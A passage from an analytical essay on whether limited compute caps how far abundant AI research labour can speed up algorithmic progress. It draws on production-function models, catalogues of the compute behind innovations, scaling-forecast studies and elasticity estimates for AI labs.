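The answer may depend on whether the benefits of an ingredient carry over from one recipe to another. If recipes are drawn independently, they don't, and knowing that one recipe is good doesn't help predict whether similar ones are. Suppose instead that each ingredient multiplies a and b by two independent factors, which typically raise or lower each by about 10%, and that a lab uses whichever ingredients work best with its amounts of compute and labour. With 100 ingredients to choose from, a lab with equal amounts of compute and labour gains about threefold from unlimited labour. With 200 it gains about tenfold, and each further doubling of the number of ingredients squares the gain.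 The elasticity also gets closer to 1 near equal inputs. The lab would then become more flexible as it learned more, even without a Pareto distribution, but only if it had separate ingredients that saved compute and could keep adding them without their benefits overlapping.

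## Do useful AI experiments differ enough in the compute they need?

To find out whether AI research has separate ways of saving compute, we would want to know how much progress each research method produced, how much compute it used, and how much labour it took. Progress divided by compute gives b, and progress divided by labour gives a. A lab is flexible only if b varies widely among the methods it can choose from at any one time, and at least partly independently of a. Nobody seems to have published data on all three quantities. There is one good catalogue of compute, a few estimates of progress, and almost nothing on labour.

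### The compute behind 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments, measured in operations (single calculations on a chip).

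Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of operations. The other 27 used from 2 × 10^18 to almost 4 × 10^23, a 200,000-fold spread. About half of the 36 each needed no more compute than training GPT-2, a model from 2019. All the experiments together used about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 3% to 15% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o's final training run.

This overstates how flexible research is, because a lab in 2024 couldn't choose between the experiments of 2017 and those of 2024. Barnett found that, excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it would rise more than 5,000-fold over the period the catalogue covers. The spread within a single year is much smaller. Of the seven innovations from 2022, two used negligible compute, and the compute for the other five differed by a factor of up to 170. All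 eight from 2024 used more than negligible compute, and seven of them used amounts within a factor of six of one another.

If we remove the growth trend, the natural logarithm of the compute has a standard deviation of about 2.5, or about 2 if we also exclude the one of the 27 that used the least compute. If b varied this much among the techniques a lab could choose from, its upper tail would resemble a Pareto with an exponent of about 1.2, as in the earlier lognormal example. Even a lab with 500 techniques could then use a great deal of extra labour. But 27 observations are far too few to estimate the tail reliably, and they measure compute, not progress per unit of compute.

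Other papers estimate the efficiency gains from some of these innovations, meaning the factor by which each one reduces the compute a model needs to reach the same performance. The table combines Barnett's figures with efficiency gains from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) and, for Chinchilla, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The last column is a rough measure of b.

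| Innovation | Operations used | Efficiency gain | Doublings of efficiency per 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of most language models (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 20–50 times | 11–14 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word positions (2021) | 1 × 10^20 | 1.7 times | 0.8 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the same calculation (2022) | 6 × 10^20 | 2–4 times (speed only) | 0.2–0.3 |
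| Chinchilla, a rule for balancing model size and data (2022) | 1 × 10^23 | 3.7 times | 0.002 |
| DeepSeekMoE, which uses only part of the model for each word (2024) | 1 × 10^23 | 2.5 times | 0.001 |

By this measure, the Transformer yielded about 10,000 times as much progress per unit of compute as DeepSeekMoE. The growth trend would account for a factor of about 450 between the two dates, which leaves a factor of 20 to 30. That is still large, but it comes from comparing one of the field's most successful ideas with a more ordinary one. A lab has to choose experiments by the progress it expects from them, and few people in 2017 could have known how much progress the Transformer would bring.

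### What different kinds of research need

An *ablation* is an experiment in which researchers train a model with and without some component to see what difference it makes. At frontier scale, ablations are among the kinds of research that need the most compute, while other kinds need hardly any. The next table compares these kinds of research with a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. The data examples come from Barnett and the post-training range from Epoch AI. The small run comes from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), which reports that it took about 45 hours on one B200, a recent Nvidia chip.

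| Kind of work | Example | Operations | Share of the large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-scale ablation | One model trained at 1% of full scale | 2 × 10^23 | 1% |
| Post-training | Turning a finished base model into a reasoning model | 2 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 | 1–30% |
| Data work | Testing whether to end training on high-quality text | 1 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| Data work | Removing duplicate lines from web pages | 3 × 10^21 | 0.01% |
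| Small run | A model with 486 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens | 2 × 10^19 | 0.0001% |
| Code optimisation | Splitting a training run across more chips | Negligible | About zero |
| Theory | Deriving how training settings should change with model size | None until someone tests it | About zero |

Code optimisation needs few operations because the new code gives mathematically the same result as the old, so researchers only have to run it briefly to see that it is faster. Eight of the nine innovations that Barnett classes as needing negligible compute are of this kind. But some code optimisations still need a lot of hardware for a short time. Researchers tested one method for spreading training across machines on chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s, the Nvidia chip that labs commonly used in 2024. A lab with plenty of labour but very few chips couldn't have run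 that test, however little total compute it took.

Other code optimisation needs only a single machine. The programmer Simon Willison describes how a colleague in the field gave an AI agent a research paper on running models too big for a computer's memory, and the agent ran 90 experiments to find the most efficient code for this.

Post-training, which adjusts a model after pre-training, has usually taken much less compute than pre-training. Barnett expects experiments on post-training have also needed less compute, but warns that this may change as labs spend more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

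Labs' budgets give a very different impression from Barnett's catalogue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final training runs. That estimate relies on press reports and guesses about the size of each run, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies. Final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

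The other $4.5 billion would have bought OpenAI about 1.6 × 10^27 operations, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a fifth of its top speed. That is around a thousand times as many as all the experiments in Barnett's catalogue used together. Some of the money paid for work other than experiments, such as generating artificial training data, and some for models that OpenAI never released. The rest presumably went on failed ideas and on checking whether promising ones work at scale, and Barnett's method misses most of both.

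We can't tell from the spending totals how large the experiments were. OpenAI could have used $4.5 billion to repeat all its final runs nine times, to run 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as those runs combined, or to run 900,000 that each cost 0.001% as much. The compute bottleneck objection is much stronger if most of the useful experiments were large.

### Can small runs replace large ones?

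A small run saves compute only if its result also holds for large models. Sanderson and colleagues tested this by training models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one change at a time. In their results, a value above 1 means the change let the model reach the same accuracy with less compute.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
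| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A lab that looked only at the smaller model would have rejected both attention methods, though multi-query attention later proved useful in large models. It would also have expected far too much from the other changes. Sanderson and colleagues class those as improvements that work at any scale, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. (The values below 1 for the larger model are probably too low. Both attention methods ended with a lower error than the unmodified model, which by the paper's own definition should give a value of at least 1.)

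A lab that compared the two columns, however, would have seen that the attention methods were improving with size. Researchers often make this comparison with a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size they care about. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design, using models of under 30 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the curves to 2023 scale gives a gain of 352 times for the original Transformer recipe. That is a very long extrapolation, but the small models were enough to show that the advantage grows with scale.

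Their other results are less encouraging for small experiments. Most of the newer changes they tested, such as better activation functions and normalisation, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each. In a small model, the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold because their benefits overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues also reconstructed the efficiency gains up to 2023 at the scale of that year's models. Measured logarithmically, 88% of those gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla.

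Researchers didn't necessarily need large experiments to discover those two changes. The paper that introduced the Transformer used only 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight chips. Chinchilla used about 2,600 times as much compute, and it corrected a mistake that came partly from small experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves to a series of models and concluded that labs should put most of their extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models, and also to leaving out some of the parameters and to a training setting that should have changed with model size. More careful analysis might have caught the last two problems without large runs.

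A recent dispute about *optimizers*, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, shows how labour can make small runs more informative. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned eleven optimizers at several model sizes. The best newer ones trained models of 0.1 billion parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but models of 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. The paper also found that many claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW, and that the ranking of two optimizers could flip before the end of a run.

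In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the shrinking gains came from the settings used for the larger models. They worked out mathematically how the learning rate should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With settings chosen this way, three newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were wrong. They point out that a 2% difference in a language model's error can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so small mistakes in the settings matter a great deal.

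The two papers don't contradict each other outright, since Wen and colleagues found the 1.1-fold result when they trained on eight times the usual amount of data per parameter. But if Qiu and colleagues are right, a few pages of theory can replace many tuning runs on large models. In Jones's terms, this is a technique with a higher b, and finding it took skilled labour. Both papers tested only models with under 1.5 billion parameters, though, so the gains could still fade in much larger ones.

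AI agents have greatly reduced the human labour needed to run series of small experiments. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had let an agent experiment on a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. The same changes made a larger model train 11% faster. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, that model had 24 layers instead of 12, and the time it needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. It was still tiny by the standards of 2026, however. Many of the changes were corrections to Karpathy's code and settings, such as adding a missing multiplier. Such corrections are probably easier to find through many small experiments than a new design is.

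Agents also still waste many experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* describes them as able to run complex experiments but poor at choosing which changes to try. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents post-trained three small models over several rounds, in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. In 24 of 45 cases, the final model performed worse than the earlier version from the round with the largest gain on the agents' own stand-in test. More labour of this quality would use compute without saving much of it.

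Work on data may suit small runs better. In a small-scale test for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in publicly available training data, and found that better data accounted for most of the gain. They call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less. One reason, suggested by Gundlach and colleagues' results, is that a small test would miss most of the benefit of changes that help mainly at large scale. Still, if better data accounts for much of the progress, people and AI systems can do a lot by reading, sorting and filtering text, though they would still need training runs to find out which filters help.

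### What if experiments have to grow with the frontier?

Suppose small runs tell researchers less and less as the largest models grow, so that every experiment has to grow too. In Jones's model, every technique's b then falls together. If each unit of progress needs g times as much compute as before, every b is divided by g, and the expected pace of progress becomes

expected Y = c × (N × (K/g)^β × L^α)^(1/(α+β))

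This is the same as dividing the lab's compute by g. The elasticity of substitution is still 1 within the range where the formula holds, so growing needs don't make research rigid in that sense. But they slow progress, and they lower the ceiling by the full factor g.

In the lab with 500 techniques, equal amounts of labour and compute, an α of 5 and a β of 2.5, unlimited labour could originally multiply progress by 5.2. If compute needs rise tenfold, progress falls by more than half, and unlimited labour can then raise it by only 13%, because the lab already uses nearly the most compute-saving technique it has. With a β of 1, progress falls by only about a third, and unlimited labour could still multiply it by 26. If the lab's compute also grew tenfold, K/g would stay the same, and so would progress and the gain from unlimited labour.

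Barnett's figures suggest that the compute needed for experiments rises with frontier training compute, but more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the experiments behind each innovation. If both trends are right, a tenfold larger training run goes with experiments about 4.5 times as large. As a share of the training run, experiments shrank by nearly 40% a year. However, these are the amounts researchers used, and they may have needed less.

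Tom Davidson makes a similar point in Forethought's note. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments at, say, 1% of the size of the largest run. Davidson argues that if progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed down, and it didn't.

This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, in which the number of frontier-scale experiments limits how fast progress can go. It is weaker evidence that labour replaced those experiments. Epoch AI notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of changes that work better at larger scales. Efficiency would then have kept improving simply because labs trained bigger models, even if researchers had discovered little new. A lab whose training runs stopped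 growing would lose that source of progress.

The scarcity of frontier-scale experiments may also have eased at some labs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again with the next model. Still, a lab that had been short of large experiments for years could suddenly run more of them, so progress since then is weaker evidence for Davidson's argument.

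If a lab has a fixed number of chips, its largest training run can't use more operations than before, so experiments at 1% of that size don't need more compute either. Whether the lab can run more experiments then depends on whether better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. Forethought argues that they do. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so every b doubles. But if experiments are informative only when they use models close to the best current ones, researchers have to use the saved compute for more capable test models, and b doesn't change.

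Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026) reviewed this question in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and left it open. They write that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones and could get better at it. They also warn that labour, compute and efficiency all grew together in the past, so gains in the historical data that seem to come from research may really have depended on more compute. Davidson co-wrote the paper, which suggests that even the proponent of the argument from the past ten years doesn't consider the question settled.

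### Techniques nobody had a reason to look for

All this evidence comes from a period when compute was growing fast. Barnett's catalogue contains only successes, so it leaves out the compute that researchers spent on ideas that failed. It also leaves out most later work to check that an innovation holds up at scale. It includes two such checks, both by DeepSeek. One used about 1.3 times as much compute as the original research, and the other used a little under half as much. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they don't suggest that checking an innovation always takes far more compute than discovering it.

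Other biases make research look more dependent on compute than it is. Researchers who have plenty of chips use them, even when a smaller experiment would do. Barnett expects that researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for different kinds of innovations if compute were scarce.

In Jones's model, a lab picks the technique for which bK = aL, so the technique's ratio of b to a equals the lab's ratio of labour to compute. If every lab had the same ratio of inputs, their techniques would all have the same ratio of b to a, however varied the full menu was. The catalogue would then show rigid proportions even if labour could easily replace compute. Compute per researcher was also rising in those years, so labs had little reason to look for techniques that use more labour and less compute, and we can't tell from records of past research how many such techniques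 exist.

Universities, which had much less compute than the big labs, produced seven of the 36 innovations. One used negligible compute, five used less than 10^21 operations, and one used over 10^23. The median for the six that used a measurable amount is about 4 × 10^20, compared with 1 × 10^22 for companies. AdamW and FlashAttention, both widely used in large models, are among those that used little compute. We would expect this if people who are short of compute find techniques that need less of it. But several of the university innovations date from early on, when all experiments were smaller, and many build on discoveries that companies made with far more compute.

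We also don't know how much labour any of these innovations took. If the university researchers spent many more months per unit of progress than their colleagues in industry, experiments that need little compute take more labour, and a lab with abundant AI researchers could do more of them. If they were luckier or had better ideas, a and b were both high, and their success is weak evidence that labour can replace compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track how they divide their compute among different uses and how researchers spend their time. If companies recorded both for each project, including failed ones, along with the size of each experiment, economists could estimate a and b directly and see whether they vary together.

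## Must every route to progress include compute-heavy steps?

Even if a lab kept such records and found that a and b vary widely and independently, it could still run into a hard limit on compute. Houthakker and Jones both describe a choice among alternatives, in which a lab that is short of compute picks projects or methods that need less of it. But research also has steps that a lab can't skip or replace. A promising change to a model may have to go through a large training run before anyone trusts it. If every advance has to pass such a *confirming run*, having many ways of finding advances that use little compute doesn't help much.

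### How one required step brings back the ceiling

Take a lab with 100 units of research compute. It uses 90 to search for advances and 10 to confirm them, and makes 1 unit of progress a month. Its search is fully flexible, with a Cobb-Douglas function, but each unit of progress also takes 10 units of compute in confirming runs, and nothing can reduce that. The lab's progress is then

Y = min(progress the search finds, compute for confirming runs / 10)

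With unlimited labour, the search would need almost no compute, so the lab could use nearly all of its 100 units for confirming runs. That is enough to confirm 10 units of progress a month, so progress can rise at most tenfold. In general, the maximum multiple is 1 divided by the share of research compute that confirming runs take today. Progress can at most double if they take half, and rise at most a hundredfold if they take 1%.

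The next table shows how the lab approaches its ceiling if the search has equal exponents on compute and labour and the lab always divides its compute optimally. Each column is for a different amount of compute needed to confirm one unit of progress.

| Labour | 10 units to confirm | 2 units to confirm | Nothing to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
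| 1,000 | 9.2 | 24 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 50 | 1,054 |
| No limit | 10 | 50 | No ceiling |

If better forecasting cut the compute for confirming runs by 80%, the lab's progress would rise by only 4% at first, but its ceiling would rise from 10 to 50. With a thousand times the labour, the lab would make more than twice as much progress as it would without the cut.

Unlike a lab that runs out of techniques, this one would see the ceiling coming, because confirming runs would take a growing share of its compute. In the first column, that share is 10% at the start, 28% with ten times the labour, and 64% with a hundred times. A lab could easily track this share, but none seems to have published it. The best available hint comes from the two DeepSeek checks in Barnett's catalogue. If labs used compute only for original research and checks like these, the ceiling would be about 1.8 in one case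 and 3 in the other. Labs also use a lot of compute on ideas that fail early, which raises the ceiling, and on ideas that fail in the confirming run, which lowers it.

Required steps don't create a ceiling by themselves, though. Suppose the lab could also choose among many ways of confirming an advance, some of which used a lot of labour and very little compute. If search and confirmation each produced √(compute × labour), the lab would give half of both inputs to each and make

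Y = √(KL) / 2

This is still a Cobb-Douglas function with no ceiling, even though the lab can never replace confirmation with search. The ceiling returns only if some required step needs a minimum amount of compute that labour can't reduce.

### Are the routes to better AI really alternatives?

Tom Davidson's main reply, in the Forethought note, is that a lab doesn't have to take a route that includes compute-heavy steps. It might extrapolate from small experiments, or design much better experiments. It might also improve *scaffolding*, the software that gives a finished model tools, memory and instructions, or set up a data flywheel, in which AI systems help produce the data that improves the next ones. Davidson argues that each route has its own value of ρ and that labs will end up using the route with the most favourable value. The compute bottleneck objection therefore holds only if compute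 limits every route.

The logic holds even if the alternative is poor today. Suppose the lab in the first column could take a second route that needs no large runs but currently makes a tenth as much progress. If progress on that route grows with the square root of labour, it reaches the first route's ceiling of 10 once labour has grown 10,000-fold, and 100 after a millionfold increase.

The routes may not be separate. Better scaffolding gets more out of an existing model, but those gains may run out until someone trains a better model, in which case scaffolding and training are complements. Other routes may require the same compute-heavy step, since a lab that extrapolates from small experiments may still want to check the result at scale. Josephson concluded that the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Erdil expects a shortage of real-world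 data, which would slow a data flywheel.

Davidson's second argument is that a low maximum speed-up is hard to believe. After thinking through what a lab could do with abundant cognitive labour, and talking to AI researchers about it, he considers a maximum below ten implausible and is doubtful even about one below 30. But most of the improvements he has in mind, such as smaller experiments and better ideas, reduce the compute needed for the search, and in the example above that leaves the maximum at exactly ten. They would raise it only if they also reduced the compute needed to confirm each advance. Davidson accepts that a hard compute bottleneck is plausible, and that a sceptic could maintain that the maximum speed-up is low.

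### Weak links in the rest of the economy

In the post that Davidson was answering, Epoch AI relied on the analogy with manufacturing because it could find no good estimate of how far labour can replace experiments in AI research. It concluded that, by default, we should consider an acceleration driven by software alone unlikely.

Epoch AI pointed out that by early 2025, software libraries and AI coding tools had automated much of the programming in research, and laboratory equipment had replaced a lot of physical work. Progress didn't explode as a result, which is what we would expect if research consists of many tasks that all have to be done. But as Epoch AI conceded, this doesn't directly show how labour and experiments combine. Researchers still had a lot of thinking to do as well as experiments to run, and either could have held them back.

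More surprisingly, the economist behind the Cobb-Douglas result now stresses bottlenecks too. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the American economy as a set of tasks that are all essential, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They call such tasks *weak links*, because the scarcest ones constrain total output. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs became infinitely productive, output would rise by a factor of

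(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to cognitive work, which they take to be about a third of the economy. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth.

Part of the evidence for a low elasticity of substitution comes from computers. Computing power has grown enormously, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the economy could easily have used cheap computing in place of other things, that share should have risen. Jones (2026) concludes more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

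In these models, people are the bottleneck and machines improve quickly. A lab full of AI researchers would instead have plenty of labour and too few chips for experiments, but the same formula applies. Suppose compute makes up two thirds of a lab's research spending and confirming runs take 10% of its compute, or one fifteenth of all spending. If everything else became unlimited, progress would rise by a factor of 15^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is now the elasticity between searching and confirming. The lab could then also move all its compute to confirming runs, which would multiply that factor by ten.

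When σ is 0, this gives the same ceiling of 10 as before. When σ is 0.3, still a very low elasticity, the ceiling is about 32, and when σ is 0.5 it is 150. The calculation assumes that the lab spends its money efficiently, so that spending reflects how much each activity contributes. If σ is above zero, a more thorough search can partly make up for fewer confirming runs, for instance because researchers confirm only the changes they are least sure about. The tenfold limit therefore depends on the very strict requirement that each unit of progress receive its full amount of confirmation, however carefully researchers have prepared it.

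### Choosing a technique and completing the tasks

Jones's two models are compatible because the 2005 model describes how a producer chooses a technique for a whole job, while the model with Tonetti describes how the tasks within a job combine. The elasticity of 0.3 in the model with Tonetti is between tasks, not between labour and capital.

In the newer model, producers also choose a technique within each task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they once did it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Producers use whichever technique is cheapest, and Jones and Tonetti point out that this makes the elasticity between capital and labour higher than the elasticity between tasks. In the lab with flexible menus for both search and confirmation, the elasticity was 0 between the two tasks but 1 between compute and labour.

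Jones and Tonetti calculate how American private business would have grown if no further tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports both sides of the argument about AI research. Weak links are a severe constraint while businesses do those tasks the same way, but for seventy years businesses kept finding new ways to do them. The 87% figure is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks were automated. Halving those estimates lowers the minimum rate at which machines outpaced people from 3.6% a year to 0.1%.

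Jones and Tonetti also consider what happens if machines can never do 5% of tasks. With σ at 0.3, perfect automation of the other 95% raises output only about 3.6-fold, and from then on the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. A confirming run that always needed the same amount of compute would limit a lab's progress in the same way.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli applies a task model to AI research itself. AI systems can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest, with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can't go faster than the pace of human researchers working alone multiplied by

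(1 / share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

This is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90%. The exponent is larger than in Jones and Tonetti's formula because people move to the tasks that AI can't do. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people, AI has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough, and each chip has to supply AI labour more and more efficiently. Tadepalli drew the model's inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates and found that both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion.

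Besides experimental compute, the model leaves out the complete automation of research, and it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task. Its σ measures how well one research task replaces another, and so how well AI work replaces human work, but not how well either replaces experiments. So although learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, this doesn't show that substitution for experiments hardly matters.

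If research in this model also required confirming runs on a fixed stock of chips, a lasting acceleration would have to meet a third condition, which is that the compute needed to confirm each unit of research keeps falling fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Nobody has good data on this. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who both worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list experiments among several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming.

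### Can labs redesign the confirming run?

The disagreement is over whether labour can reduce the compute needed for confirmation. Trammell uses a robot factory as an analogy. However many engineers join the factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test each improvement on the line before making the next. But with an accurate enough simulator of the line, they could run many tests at once.

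A lab can't simulate a large training run exactly without doing about as much computation as the run itself. To use less, it has to forecast the result from something smaller, and it is hard to know when to trust such forecasts. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small runs alone can never establish that their results hold at scale, so someone has to check with larger runs. This is the best argument that some compute-heavy steps are required. But the paper also cites a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

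In that case, a lab needs to check its forecasting method, which it can use for many advances. If one large run showed that the method worked for the next 50 changes, confirmation would take a fiftieth of the compute needed to check each change separately. The lab would have to repeat the check when it moved to much larger models or a different kind of change, because the method might fail there. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that the promise of predicting large runs from small ones has "proved difficult to keep", and cites the conflict between the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies. Most successful forecasts have also been of a model's average error in predicting text, which changes smoothly with size. Other things labs care about, such as how a model behaves over a long task, may be harder to forecast.

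Some of the unreliability of small runs comes from how researchers set them up, which they can change. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested whether small models rank sets of training data in the same order as large ones do. With the usual learning rates, the agreement was modest, with a rank correlation below 0.75 (1 would be perfect agreement). Lowering the learning rate in the small runs improved the agreement on nearly every measure. A lab can adopt this change without using more compute per run, but the project that found and tested it took more than 20,000 training runs, some on the larger models.

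*Predictable Scaling* (2026) reports that forecasting used 79% to 88% less compute on industrial models that predict clicks and purchases. The method tests a proposed change on a small model, then corrects the result with a statistical model trained on earlier changes whose effects at full size were known. If a lab could cut the compute for its confirming runs by the same proportion, the ceiling of 10 would rise to between 48 and 83. That is far from certain, because the models tested weren't language models and the tests covered only 14 new changes on one system and 7 on another. The correction also helped unevenly, reducing the error of the small runs by 67% and 57% on two measures of clicks but by only 10% on a measure of purchases.

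Labs could also confirm several changes in one run. Suppose one in five candidate changes fails at scale. If a lab tests them in groups of three and retests each change in any group that fails, it needs about one run per successful change, compared with 1.25 if it tests them all separately. This saves few runs because about half of the groups fail. If researchers get so good at choosing candidates that only one in a hundred fails, the lab can test them in groups of ten and needs only about 0.2 runs per successful change, which raises the ceiling about fivefold. Abundant labour would help, because selecting candidates well mostly takes careful thought. But the method works less well if a good change can mask the harm from a bad one, or if the changes interfere with one another, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined several.

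With good enough forecasts, a lab might skip the confirming run and put a change straight into its next full training run. If a confirming run takes 5% as much compute as the full run, skipping it saves compute on average whenever the change has less than a 5% chance of ruining the full run. A fixed stock of chips would then limit how often the lab could train a new model, but not how many improvements went into each one. But the risk grows with the number of untested changes. If each of 50 such changes had a 1% chance of ruining the run, the run would fail about 40% of the time.

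## What do estimates of substitution in research show?

If AI research is rigid as a whole, we should be able to see it in how labs have responded to falling compute prices. Whitfill and Wu used this idea to make the first estimate of σ for the leading AI companies. A lab that minimises its costs and has a CES production function uses compute and labour in the ratio

K/L = constant × (w/r)^σ

where w is researchers' pay and r is the price of compute. If we plot the logarithm of K/L against the logarithm of w/r, the slope is σ.

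Whitfill and Wu estimated this slope from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and based the price of compute on the cost of renting chips. They took pay data from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

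They estimated σ in two ways. One counted raw compute and gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour replaces compute very easily and progress has no ceiling. The other counted frontier-scale experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute a company used for training, and gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, so this is in effect zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

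The results differ because, relative to pay, the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Compute per employee rose by a larger factor than the relative price of compute fell, as we would expect if compute and researchers are good substitutes. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so frontier-scale experiments became more expensive relative to pay. Companies didn't cut back on these experiments, as we would expect if researchers can't do without them.

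Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| | Raw compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
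| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which again implies a ceiling on progress. With two thirds of the weight on compute, progress could rise at most about 30-fold. The estimate is also close enough to 1 to be consistent with Cobb-Douglas.

The standard errors are probably too small, since they are based on only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the underlying data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42 for the two main estimates. The 95% range for frontier-scale experiments then extends up to about 0.7, so even this estimate is compatible with the figure for manufacturing.

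### The missing data on research compute

A bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company and year. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong as a result.

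The algebra shows how serious this is. Write T for training compute. Their equation for frontier-scale experiments is

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln T

If K is always T/3, we can replace ln K with ln T and a constant, then subtract ln T from both sides:

−ln L = constant + σ × ln(w/r) − σ × ln T

The estimate of −0.10 measures only how staff numbers varied with relative prices among observations with similar training compute. It no longer involves research compute and contains no information about how many experiments anyone ran.

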